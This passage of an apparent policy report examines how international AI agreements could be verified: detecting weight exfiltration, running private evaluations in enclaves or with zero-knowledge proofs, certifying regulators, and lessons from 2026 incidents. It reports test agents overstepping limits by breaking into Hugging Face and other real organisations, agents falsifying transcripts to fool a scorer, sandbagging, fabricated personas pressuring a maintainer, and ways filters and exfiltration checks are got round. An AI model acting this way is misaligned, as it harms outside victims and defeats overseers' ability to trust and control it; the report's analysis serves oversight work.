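In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check reduced the usable share of the traffic to less than 0.5%. For the one-terabyte model, this would leave the thief at most 5 gigabytes a day. The table also includes an intermediate case and one in which the thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, as developers sometimes do to run a model more cheaply.

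| Data the thief can take each day | Full weights (1,000 GB) | Compressed weights (250 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 6 hours |
| 100 GB | 10 days | 2.5 days |
| 5 GB | 200 days | 50 days |

If stealing the model takes 200 days, the developer has time to notice, and the model may no longer be worth stealing by the end. Fifty days gives less protection on both counts. Rinberg and colleagues tested models much smaller than the leading ones, so the figures for a one-terabyte model are projections.

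A verifier would also need the total amount of data leaving the whole site. A thief who controlled 10,000 servers could steal the complete weights by leaking only 0.1 gigabytes from each, which might look unremarkable in any single server's log.

### One log, three possible culprits

Suppose the log shows 1,000 gigabytes going to an unknown address overnight. An intruder may have sent them, or an employee with a valid password, or the model while carrying out a task. The number of bytes is the same in each case, but if the file's fingerprint matches that of the weights, the verifier has enough evidence to require the developer to act.

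Developers have treated model theft and model escape together for years. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since rewritten, listed both a stolen model and a model that escapes on its own among the dangers its containment measures were meant to address. The safety assessor would still have to determine why a model had sent its weights out.

The checking method of Rinberg and colleagues works less evenly across the three culprits than the log does, because it detects answers that the model would not have produced. If the model itself had learned to put its weights into its answers, the trusted computer would produce the same answers and the check would detect nothing, as they acknowledge. A limit on bytes would still slow the leak, so a verifier who wants to cover all three culprits should not replace that limit with this check.

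The network log doesn't record an employee who walks out with a disk. If the traffic is encrypted, the log may show only its size and destination, which makes it hard to tell a terabyte of weights from a terabyte of customer backups. The developer also controls the log and may be reluctant to share evidence that its weights were stolen. An inspector would need a copy that neither the developer's staff nor its agents could alter.

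Chip records are unlikely to reveal a stolen model after the theft. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the one-terabyte model, and two ordinary servers with eight chips each could run it. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for operations with thousands of chips. Even the strictest agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten examine sets its monitoring threshold at 16 H100s, the number in those two servers.

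### Which rules the records can settle

How much a security verifier can do without judging models depends on what the parties have promised.

| Rule | What the verifier needs | Judgement about the model |
|---|---|---|
| A state may own no more than a set number of chips | Ownership records and a search for hidden sites | None |
| Chips must stay at declared sites | Location checks and inspections | None |
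| No training run may exceed a set number of operations | Logs of chip use, checked against power or network records | None, if training can be told apart from other work |
| Listed weights may not leave approved sites | Outbound-data logs and fingerprints | None, once somebody has drawn up the list |
| Developers may not use certain training methods | Training code and data | Expert review of how the developer made the model |
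| Developers may not release a model that can break into hardened networks | Capability tests | A full evaluation |

The rule on training runs has to distinguish training from inference, the work of running a finished model for its users, because chips do both and an agreement would probably allow inference. A draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would therefore restrict how quickly chips can exchange data. Large training runs need fast links between many chips, whereas inference can manage with less. An inspector could check the links without seeing any model. But Baker and colleagues note that developers increasingly use one model's output as training data for another, so part of the work of making a new model now looks like inference.

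A rule on training methods requires inspectors to examine the developer's work much more closely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to enforce a ban on certain kinds of research. Developers would submit their training code, and inspectors would check it for forbidden new methods. If the agreement limited the use of AI-written training data, inspectors might run software to detect it. A developer could still invent a forbidden method on a small secret cluster and use it later in a large declared run, where the number of operations would look normal. Only someone who understood the code would notice, and that person would need much the same expertise as a safety assessor.

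Rules that can be checked from records alone are also crude. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would forbid a harmless weather model that exceeded it and permit a smaller model that had learned to attack power stations. A rule about capability would permit the first and forbid the second, but the security verifier would again depend on test results. Governments that want separate bodies may have to accept some wrong decisions from a simple rule, and how many depends on where they set the limit.

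Setting that limit requires knowing what models of a given size can do, which is a safety question. The IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium rests on physics that doesn't change, but better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given skill. If the amount halved every year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over three years to cover the same models. By then a 1,000-chip site could exceed the new limit in a month. The inspector could keep counting chips and operations without assessing safety, but the people who set the limit would need new capability tests every time they revised it.

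## Technical designs for checking without disclosure

Testing a model reveals far more about it than counting chips does, and the developer, the testers and their governments all want to hide some of that information from one another. Separable disclosure is therefore hardest to achieve for capability results, the evidence that security verification and safety assessment both need most. Engineers have designed ways for an inspector to learn the result of a test and little else, and Google and Anthropic published trials of two of these designs in 2026.

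### What could leak, and to whom

| Information | Who should not have it | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | The developer | Train the model to pass them, or to fail them on purpose |
| A model's weak points | Criminals and hostile governments | Get past its filters, or hijack an agent that runs on it |
| Capability scores | Rival states and companies | Decide which model to steal, or speed up their own work |
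| Training methods | Rival states and companies | Build a similar model more cheaply |
| The existence of an unreleased model | Rival states and companies | Go after the developer's staff and servers early |

Test tasks are an unusual secret because the testers must keep them from the developer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models. Such leaks can be accidental, but a deliberate one would be worse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to underperform on them.

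A safety finding can help an attacker because it has to describe a weakness precisely enough for someone to repair it. Suppose an assessor reports that a model refuses to write malicious software when a user asks directly, but complies when the user spreads the request over several messages. The developer needs that detail to fix the filter, but until the fix is ready, anyone else who learns it can use it to get around the filter. A rival government would also learn that the model can write the software, which would give it more reason to steal the weights and show its own researchers that the skill is achievable.

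### What a verdict gives away

An inspectorate could report only whether a model is above or below a threshold, but the answers to several such questions add up. Take a model that scores 63 out of 100, and a verifier who may ask whether the score is above any number he likes. He asks about 50 (yes), 75 (no), 62.5 (yes), 68.75 (no), 65.6 (no), 64.1 (no) and 63.3 (no). He now knows that the score is between 62.5 and 63.3. Each answer halves the range, so after n answers its width is:

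100 / 2ⁿ

Seven answers give 100 / 128, or about 0.8 points. The developer might as well have handed over the score.

If the agreement fixes a single threshold at 60, the verifier learns only which side of 60 the model is on. He gets no warning that a model is approaching the threshold, because a model at 59 looks the same to him as a model at 5. He also can't tell when a result is close enough that chance could have decided it. On a test of 100 independent tasks, a model with a true success rate of 65% will score 60 or less about 17% of the time. The verifier would ask for another run if he saw a score of 59, but he has no reason to when he sees only "below".

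A limit on queries is more flexible. Two questions leave a range of 25 points, and three leave 12.5. The limit has to cover all versions of a model together, because a developer may save many that barely differ, and asking one freely chosen question about each of seven versions would reveal almost as much as asking seven about one version. It also has to cover every agency that might share its answers. The limit weakens assurance when something suspicious turns up after the verifier has asked the last question.

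With pooled reporting, an inspectorate knows every result but tells governments only the total, such as 3 of 12 models crossing the threshold. Governments then can't check whether the developers of those three models have tightened their security, so they have to trust the inspectorate to check. Pooling also stops hiding individual results if reports come too often. If the next report adds one model and counts 4 of 13 above the threshold, and the earlier results haven't changed, the new model must have crossed it.

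Cryptography can enforce some of these limits. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) describes a scheme in which each participant proves that a model's error on its own private data is below a published threshold, without revealing the error. A central server then counts the proofs. The models were tiny by current standards. The server can also still work out who failed, because a participant whose error is too high produces no proof.

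None of these measures hides that a test took place, so a developer that asks for a test of a new model reveals that it has one. It could avoid this by submitting a model every month, whether or not it had a new one, but the testers would then spend much of their time on models they had already seen.

### Running a test inside an enclave

Somebody still has to run the test, and would normally see both the tasks and the model. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory and uses a secret key, built in by the manufacturer, to sign a fingerprint of the software the enclave is running. Outsiders can check this signed statement, called an attestation, against the manufacturer's certificates.

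Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an evaluation around such hardware, and Trask and colleagues designed a similar one. An inspection along these lines would have six steps:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, and the testers publish a fingerprint of the test. Neither can now swap files unnoticed.
2. One of them starts an enclave with software that both have approved. Each compares the attested fingerprint of that software with the one it expects.
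3. The developer encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them, and uploads them. The testers do the same with the test.
4. The enclave checks both files against the published fingerprints and runs the test, with no way for the model or the test code to send data out.
5. The enclave signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model, the test and the software to the result.
6. Only the verdict and the signed statement leave, and the enclave shuts down.

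If the developer later serves the model from an enclave too, a customer or an inspector can use the signed statement to confirm that it is the version the testers used.

The second step is difficult because the software includes the developer's code for running the model, which is often a trade secret, and because hidden code could copy the test questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code, as long as those parts call only functions from an approved list. The list would include functions such as matrix multiplication but none that can send data anywhere, such as opening a network connection.

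Early trials were small. In 2024, the UK's AISI and Anthropic tested GPT-2, by then an obsolete model, on five questions. Schnabl and colleagues ran three standard benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their enclave could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models, so it produced fewer than two tokens a second. Running the model this way cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Enclaves on Nvidia's H100 GPUs have largely removed the delay and added expense. Trask and colleagues report less than 5% extra computation, though their source is Nvidia.

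Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, then ran what they believe is the first such test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a private benchmark covering hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, an auditing institute, supplied the encrypted questions and judged the answers.

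The trial showed that a developer and an auditor would trust an enclave with real secrets, but it fell short of the full design. AVERI's staff read the model's answers, whereas the full design would release only a verdict. Google's engineers could not rewrite all the proprietary code in time, and AVERI agreed to go ahead although it could not inspect some of it. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its source code. The enclave also ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the computer's owner, but here the owner was also the developer being tested. AVERI could reasonably accept that arrangement from a company that had volunteered, but a Chinese inspector would be unlikely to accept it from an American company.

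### Enclaves between rival states

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask whether the United States and China could check each other's models this way. An evaluation between states has to test the right model, protect both sides' secrets and measure what it is meant to measure. Scher and Thiergart consider the first two requirements "nearly solved in theory" for basic evaluations, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand a government determined to cheat. Nvidia did not design its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks, and no one has tested them enough in the real world to be confident in them. If the enclaves' flaws cannot be fixed, secure evaluations could be several years away.

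Later findings support the doubt. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, which researchers disclosed in 2025, that extract secrets from enclaves using a device fitted between the memory and the rest of the machine. Both exploit the fact that current enclaves encrypt the same data in the same place identically every time. Manufacturers would have to change the processor itself to fix this, and *TEE Anchor* treats waiting for a robust fix as unrealistic for now.

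The attacks require physical access to the hardware. A cloud company can control that access with locks and guards, but in an inspection between states, the enclave may be in the inspected state's own data centre. That state would then have as long as it needed to work on the hardware and might extract the other side's test questions. If it also extracted the chip's secret key, it could sign results for tests that never took place. Moving the enclave to the inspector's country would reverse the risk, because the inspector could then try to extract the developer's weights.

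Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes results harder to fake but a leak more likely. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of breaking each of three types of enclave, independently of the others. The chance that it breaks all three, which it would have to do to forge a consistent result, is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. Breaking any one of them is enough to steal the test, and the chance of breaking at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

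Model size is a further limit. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, Nvidia's enclaves worked with only one GPU at a time. Newer chips also encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so larger models should fit. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarises a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current systems as typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes. It also says that attestations from inside an adversary's data centre are probably not enough on their own against a state, and recommends adding tamper-detecting enclosures and outside measurements such as power use.

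The alternative is to send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could watch the developer's own staff run the tests, or work in a data centre that both states trust. For another kind of check, they mention inspectors who live on site and have little contact with their home country. Using inspectors would require no new chips, but they would remember what they saw, and the inspections in Iraq showed how quickly an inspected state can stop trusting them.

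### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. The developer commits to the model's weights by publishing a fingerprint of them. It then runs the model and proves, without revealing the weights, that a model with that fingerprint gave a particular answer to a particular question.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main technique. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying tables of numbers, and each number in the result is a long sum. The checker tests a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, sending the prover a random challenge in each, so a sum of about a million terms (2²⁰) takes 20 rounds. A prover that starts with a false total will almost certainly fail, because it would have to guess the challenges in advance to keep its answers consistent.

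South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied zero-knowledge proofs to test scores. Publishing a separate proof for each answer would expose the answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model, so the paper also describes a further proof that adds up the correct answers and reveals only the score. The proofs still revealed the general type of model, and the models tested were small.

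Proving has since become much faster. The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 2.6 tokens a second, according to Xia and colleagues. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a checker needs about 17 seconds to verify a proof for 1,024 tokens. Producing the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

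Proving a test is affordable because a test is short compared with everyday use. If each of 500 questions takes 1,024 tokens, including the answer, the proofs cover 512,000 tokens and take one H100 about 78 minutes. At $2 per chip-hour, they cost less than $3. Proving one attempt at an AISI cyber range, with its budget of 100 million tokens, would take one chip 10.5 days at the same speed and cost about $500. Proofs for the leading models probably cost more, but a government could afford many times these amounts.

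The main obstacle for agent tests is that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far fewer than an agent needs to attack a network. FlashProve also proves the behaviour of a simplified version of the model, which uses whole-number arithmetic and no random sampling, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Solberg, who presents a rival system in *Sable* (2026), reports that the simplified version's preferred next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The proof can't show whether the two versions have the same dangerous skills, which a security verifier would want to know.

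These systems can also leak gradually, much as verdicts do. Solberg's own system is not zero-knowledge, and he calculates that about 20,000 proofs, or 40 runs of a 500-question test, would give away a closed model's weights. Anthropic warns that the time taken to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that an honest developer whose real model departs from the simplified one will sometimes be unable to produce a proof, and that this failure depends on hidden calculations inside the model. The preprint proposes proofs for the model as it actually runs, but they check only random samples. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass.

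The bigger drawback for an inspector is that a proof of this kind exposes the test questions to the developer, even though it hides the weights from the testers. The developer has to run the model on the questions to produce the proof, so the testers can treat them as secret only once. This is acceptable for questions that are easy to replace but wasteful for a range that took five months to build. For such tests, an enclave is the better choice if the hardware can be trusted. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is cautious about both methods. In its design, checkers would examine samples of recorded evidence on computers cut off from all networks, and would use zero-knowledge proofs only if they mature.

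### Whether it was the right test

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular model got a particular result on a particular test, but not that the test was any good. For example, a developer could present a genuine attestation that its model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks, even if the testers had allowed only one attempt at each task and a tenth of the tokens a serious attacker would use.

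Attestation helps a little with this. The signed fingerprint of the test software can also cover the number of attempts and the token budget, so an inspector can confirm that the testers used the agreed settings. Somebody still has to judge whether those settings would draw out the model's full ability. If the model deliberately underperforms, the enclave will sign the low score like any other. Scher and Thiergart list proof against such sandbagging among the things verifiers would need, but add that it may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

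Secrecy makes a bad test harder to notice. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarks, raises the problem of how to audit the quality of questions that no outsider may see. Testers could let an auditor acceptable to both sides read a random sample and then retire those questions. Transcripts are a harder problem, because testers need them to catch a model cheating, but no one reads them if only a verdict leaves the enclave. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rival states might jointly build an AI evaluator that both trust to examine a model and report back. The states would then have the same problem with the evaluator as with the original model, because they would have to agree that it was competent and honest.

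With these designs, a security verifier no longer has to trust the safety assessor's account of which version the assessor tested or what the result was. The assessor can keep the transcripts, and the verifier can rely on a signed verdict. The verifier still depends on the assessor's skill in designing the test.

### Certifying the regulator instead of the model

An international body could avoid most of these secrets by never testing a model. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would set standards and certify countries, and each certified country would regulate the companies on its territory. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) summarises the proposal and its precedents, which include the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering.

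Countries would enforce compliance through trade. In the basic version, participating countries choose to restrict imports from and exports to trading partners that don't comply. In the stronger version, a country must write such restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Punishment would then be automatic unless governments acted together to prevent it, whereas they usually have to act together to punish a rule-breaker.

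Harack lists as one advantage a lower risk of spreading sensitive knowledge. The weights and the test questions could stay with the national regulator, which already has to deal with the developer. But the certifier would need more than laws and organisation charts, which describe only how regulation is meant to work. It would have to establish that the regulator had the power to stop a release and was independent of the ministry that promotes the industry, as the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires for nuclear power. It would also need the regulator's thresholds and test methods, and some evidence of how well the regulator applies them.

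The best evidence would be the regulator's finished case files. Suppose a regulator has decided 40 cases and got four of them badly wrong. A certifier who reads 10 files at random has a 30% chance of missing all four, and one who reads 20 has about a 5% chance. The files contain scores and weak points, and sometimes reveal unannounced models. The certifier could read them on the regulator's premises and take no copies, as nuclear inspectors do with sensitive design drawings. It would also need a complete list of cases to sample from, because the regulator could otherwise leave out the embarrassing ones, but the list alone would reveal unreleased models.

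A certifier could learn something about a regulator's skill without seeing any company's secrets. It could take an open-weight model, train it to hide a known ability, and send it to every regulator for testing. A regulator that failed to find the ability would probably miss it in a commercial model too. Passing would prove less, because staff might try harder on a model they suspected was a test.

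*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) finds strong benefits from handling model evaluations internationally. It cites harms that cross borders, companies that move to wherever the rules are weakest, and governments that lack the capacity to regulate. Even if models were left to national regulators, common standards reinforced by trade restrictions would deal with the problem of companies moving. But a small country without expert testers would still need help from abroad, and whoever provided it would see its developers' models.

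Certification suits safety assessment better than security verification. A national regulator has good reason to stop a company from causing an accident at home, but much less reason to expose its own government for breaking an agreement. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, which leaves out anything built under the state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Other governments would still have to rely on chip records, interviews and their own intelligence services to find out whether a certified country was secretly training such a model.

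## Evidence from the incidents of 2026

An enclave can keep a test's results private only while the model stays inside the test. In 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI were testing acted against real organisations that had nothing to do with the exercises. These were experiments that went wrong, and the affected organisations saw them as intrusions, so a safety body and a security body would both have had reason to investigate.

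### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that somebody had broken into its production network. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder was an autonomous system of AI agents. The company's investigators used a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched, but they could not tell which model was behind it. They thought it might be a commercial model whose filters somebody had defeated, or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

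The intrusion came from a test at OpenAI. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI says it was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the usual cyber filters and meant to isolate the agents from the internet. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, played a smaller part.

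OpenAI let two staff members of METR (a research organisation that evaluates AI models) and a colleague from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had also meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

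Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR found that the agents were looking for a way to pass anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret answers the tasks required. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not found its answer in the intended way. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never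 set up that check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

In its own account, OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online. The difference matters to a safety assessor because a developer could keep answer keys out of reach, but that would not stop agents that wanted to fool the scorer. It hardly matters to Hugging Face, which lost the same code and credentials either way.

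METR also looked at why so many agents joined the attack, and the agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised it as out of bounds and unethical but expected it to help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. An assessor who had tested one agent at a time might not have predicted this.

### Which records settled the cause

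OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led its staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems, but they did not connect this to the break-in. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

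| Record | Who held it | What it helped to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the intruder's actions | Hugging Face | What the intruder reached |
| Stolen credentials, server name and storage account | Both companies | Where the intruder came from |
| Instructions for the test | OpenAI | Whether anyone had ordered the attack |
| Message board and the agents' reasoning | OpenAI | Why the agents attacked |
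| Training records | OpenAI | How the behaviour developed |

The source of the attack was unknown for days, until a handful of identifiers revealed it. A security verifier with those identifiers from both companies could have matched them without reading a transcript. But to find out whether the attack was deliberate, the verifier would have needed the instructions and the agents' reasoning, which are mainly the safety assessor's records.

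The reasoning records were not entirely reliable. Some agents tried to falsify the record of their work to deceive the scorer, and METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small, obvious trial edits, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored it, but METR thinks agents probably did not change the messages in any important way.

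There were also far too many transcripts for three people to read, so METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but says it might not have noticed if the model had.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to the model's training. In old records, it found that agents had learned to probe systems outside their task, were sometimes rewarded for it, and did it more often as one training run progressed. METR could not check this explanation because how the behaviour arose was outside the agreed scope. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

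### Warnings that did not meet

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem earlier. Around 26 May one internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led on-call staff to similar activity in a cyber test, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. Staff took the service offline, fixed the flaws they knew about, and let cyber tests resume on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' communication with one another mattered.

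These failures happened within one company, where nobody needed a treaty or a security clearance to pass on a warning. Separate public bodies could easily repeat them. A security body that received only the June alert would have seen suspicious traffic inside a test network and might have accepted that it came from a test. A safety body that received only the May observations would have learned that agents were cooperating without permission, but not that they could take over the systems around them. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response.

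A company can centralize information more easily than a government can, so this is only modest evidence for using a single public body. Two bodies might do as well if each had to send the other every report of an agent crossing a boundary, even when the crossing looked harmless.

Jurisdiction would also have shifted as the facts emerged. On 16 July the case looked like a crime by an unknown attacker, so it would have gone to a security body. Four days later it was mainly a case for the safety assessor. Under the American agencies' October guidance, it would count as a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. A verifier responsible only for tracking model weights would have had little to do, since OpenAI says that what its agents took from Hugging Face included credentials, code and data.

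### Other tests that reached real organisations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything.

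Much of what happened resulted from the prompts. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left the internet available, so the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour.

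Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the training that should keep a model to its developer's intentions. The prompts support this view, though it is also convenient for Anthropic, whose own test went wrong. Opus 4.7's behaviour fits this view less well, because the model continued after recognising that its target was real. An unreleased research model stopped when it recognised the same thing. Anthropic is right to be cautious about treating this difference as progress, because there were only three incidents and no controlled comparison.

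A security body that waited for victims to complain would probably never have opened a case. Anthropic found the intrusions by reviewing transcripts, though it acknowledges that the network logs could have revealed them earlier. A safety assessor with access to the transcripts might therefore have been the first to know that someone was the victim of a crime, and a strict confidentiality rule could have stopped the assessor from telling the victim.

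AISI's security team discovered its incident on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, then read the transcripts of all 122 runs, which involved seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test.

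AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so none of them broke out of containment. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompts are not a full explanation. AISI does not know exactly when the agents understood that their actions were real.

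AISI is the closest thing Britain has to a public safety assessor. If it had been solely responsible for investigating uninstructed acts by AI systems, it would have had to investigate itself. It intends to have METR carry out an independent review, but a permanent arrangement would need another body with the authority to examine the assessor's tests. A security agency could investigate what happened to the network and the outside victims, but it would need help judging the agents' reasoning.

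In another incident, in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Australian authorities had an obvious claim to investigate access to a government system, but OpenAI, a company in another country, held the best evidence of whether anyone had intended it.

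### When people give the orders

For comparison, in November 2025 Anthropic reported a deliberate attack in which a group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. People chose the targets and stepped in at a handful of important decisions, but Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

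A high degree of automation is poor evidence of an accident. The victim's log may not help much either. After the July attack, a Hugging Face investigator said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). A competent spy would also be cautious and map the network first.

The model's reasoning can also mislead an assessor. In the espionage case, the operators told Claude they were doing defensive security work. An assessor who read one session could have found Claude reasoning that it was helping with a legitimate test, much as Anthropic's models did in 2026. The records around the session differed, because customers' accounts had sent the espionage instructions, which named real organisations, while Anthropic's staff and contractor had set up the 2026 tests, whose instructions named fictional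 ones.

| Evidence | Deliberate espionage, 2025 | OpenAI's test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's log | Automated intrusion | Automated intrusion |
| Who started the agents | Outside customers | OpenAI |
| Who chose the victim | People | The agents |
| Stated purpose | Defensive testing, which was false | Capability testing, which was true |

Anthropic had the account records because the attackers were its customers. If they had run an open-weight or stolen model on their own machines, the attackers would have held those records, and investigators would have had to rely on the victims' logs and ordinary intelligence work.

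None of the 2026 incidents described here was a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its three incidents. The incidents therefore provide evidence about agents that act out of bounds, but little about how well a security verifier would handle weight theft, which it most needs to detect.

These incidents are also a small and unusual sample. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The cases described here arose in tests or training, often with filters turned off. OpenAI found in later experiments that its normal customer set-up could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Incidents may therefore be much rarer in ordinary use, or they may leave fewer records.

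Most of the evidence also comes from the organisations that ran the tests. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. This is hard to believe of the Hugging Face attack, because the victim reported it five days before OpenAI admitted its role. Outsiders have much less evidence for judging Anthropic's incidents.

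### Showing another government that it was an accident

If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of Hugging Face, the ministry would have logged a fast, well-coordinated attack from American servers. The US government could not have explained it, because OpenAI did not know for several days that its own agents were responsible.

Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November 2026. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that he thinks a hotline could help, but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. He points to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow, and argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake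 a technical failure for an attack.

The two countries have begun to set up such a channel. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit to establish a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Earlier in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. The leaders were due to discuss the idea again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, and Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a 23 November discussion of the channel's progress.

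When the leaders left for Shenzhen, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Security verification would cover a stolen model, but an intrusion could fall under either security verification or safety assessment.

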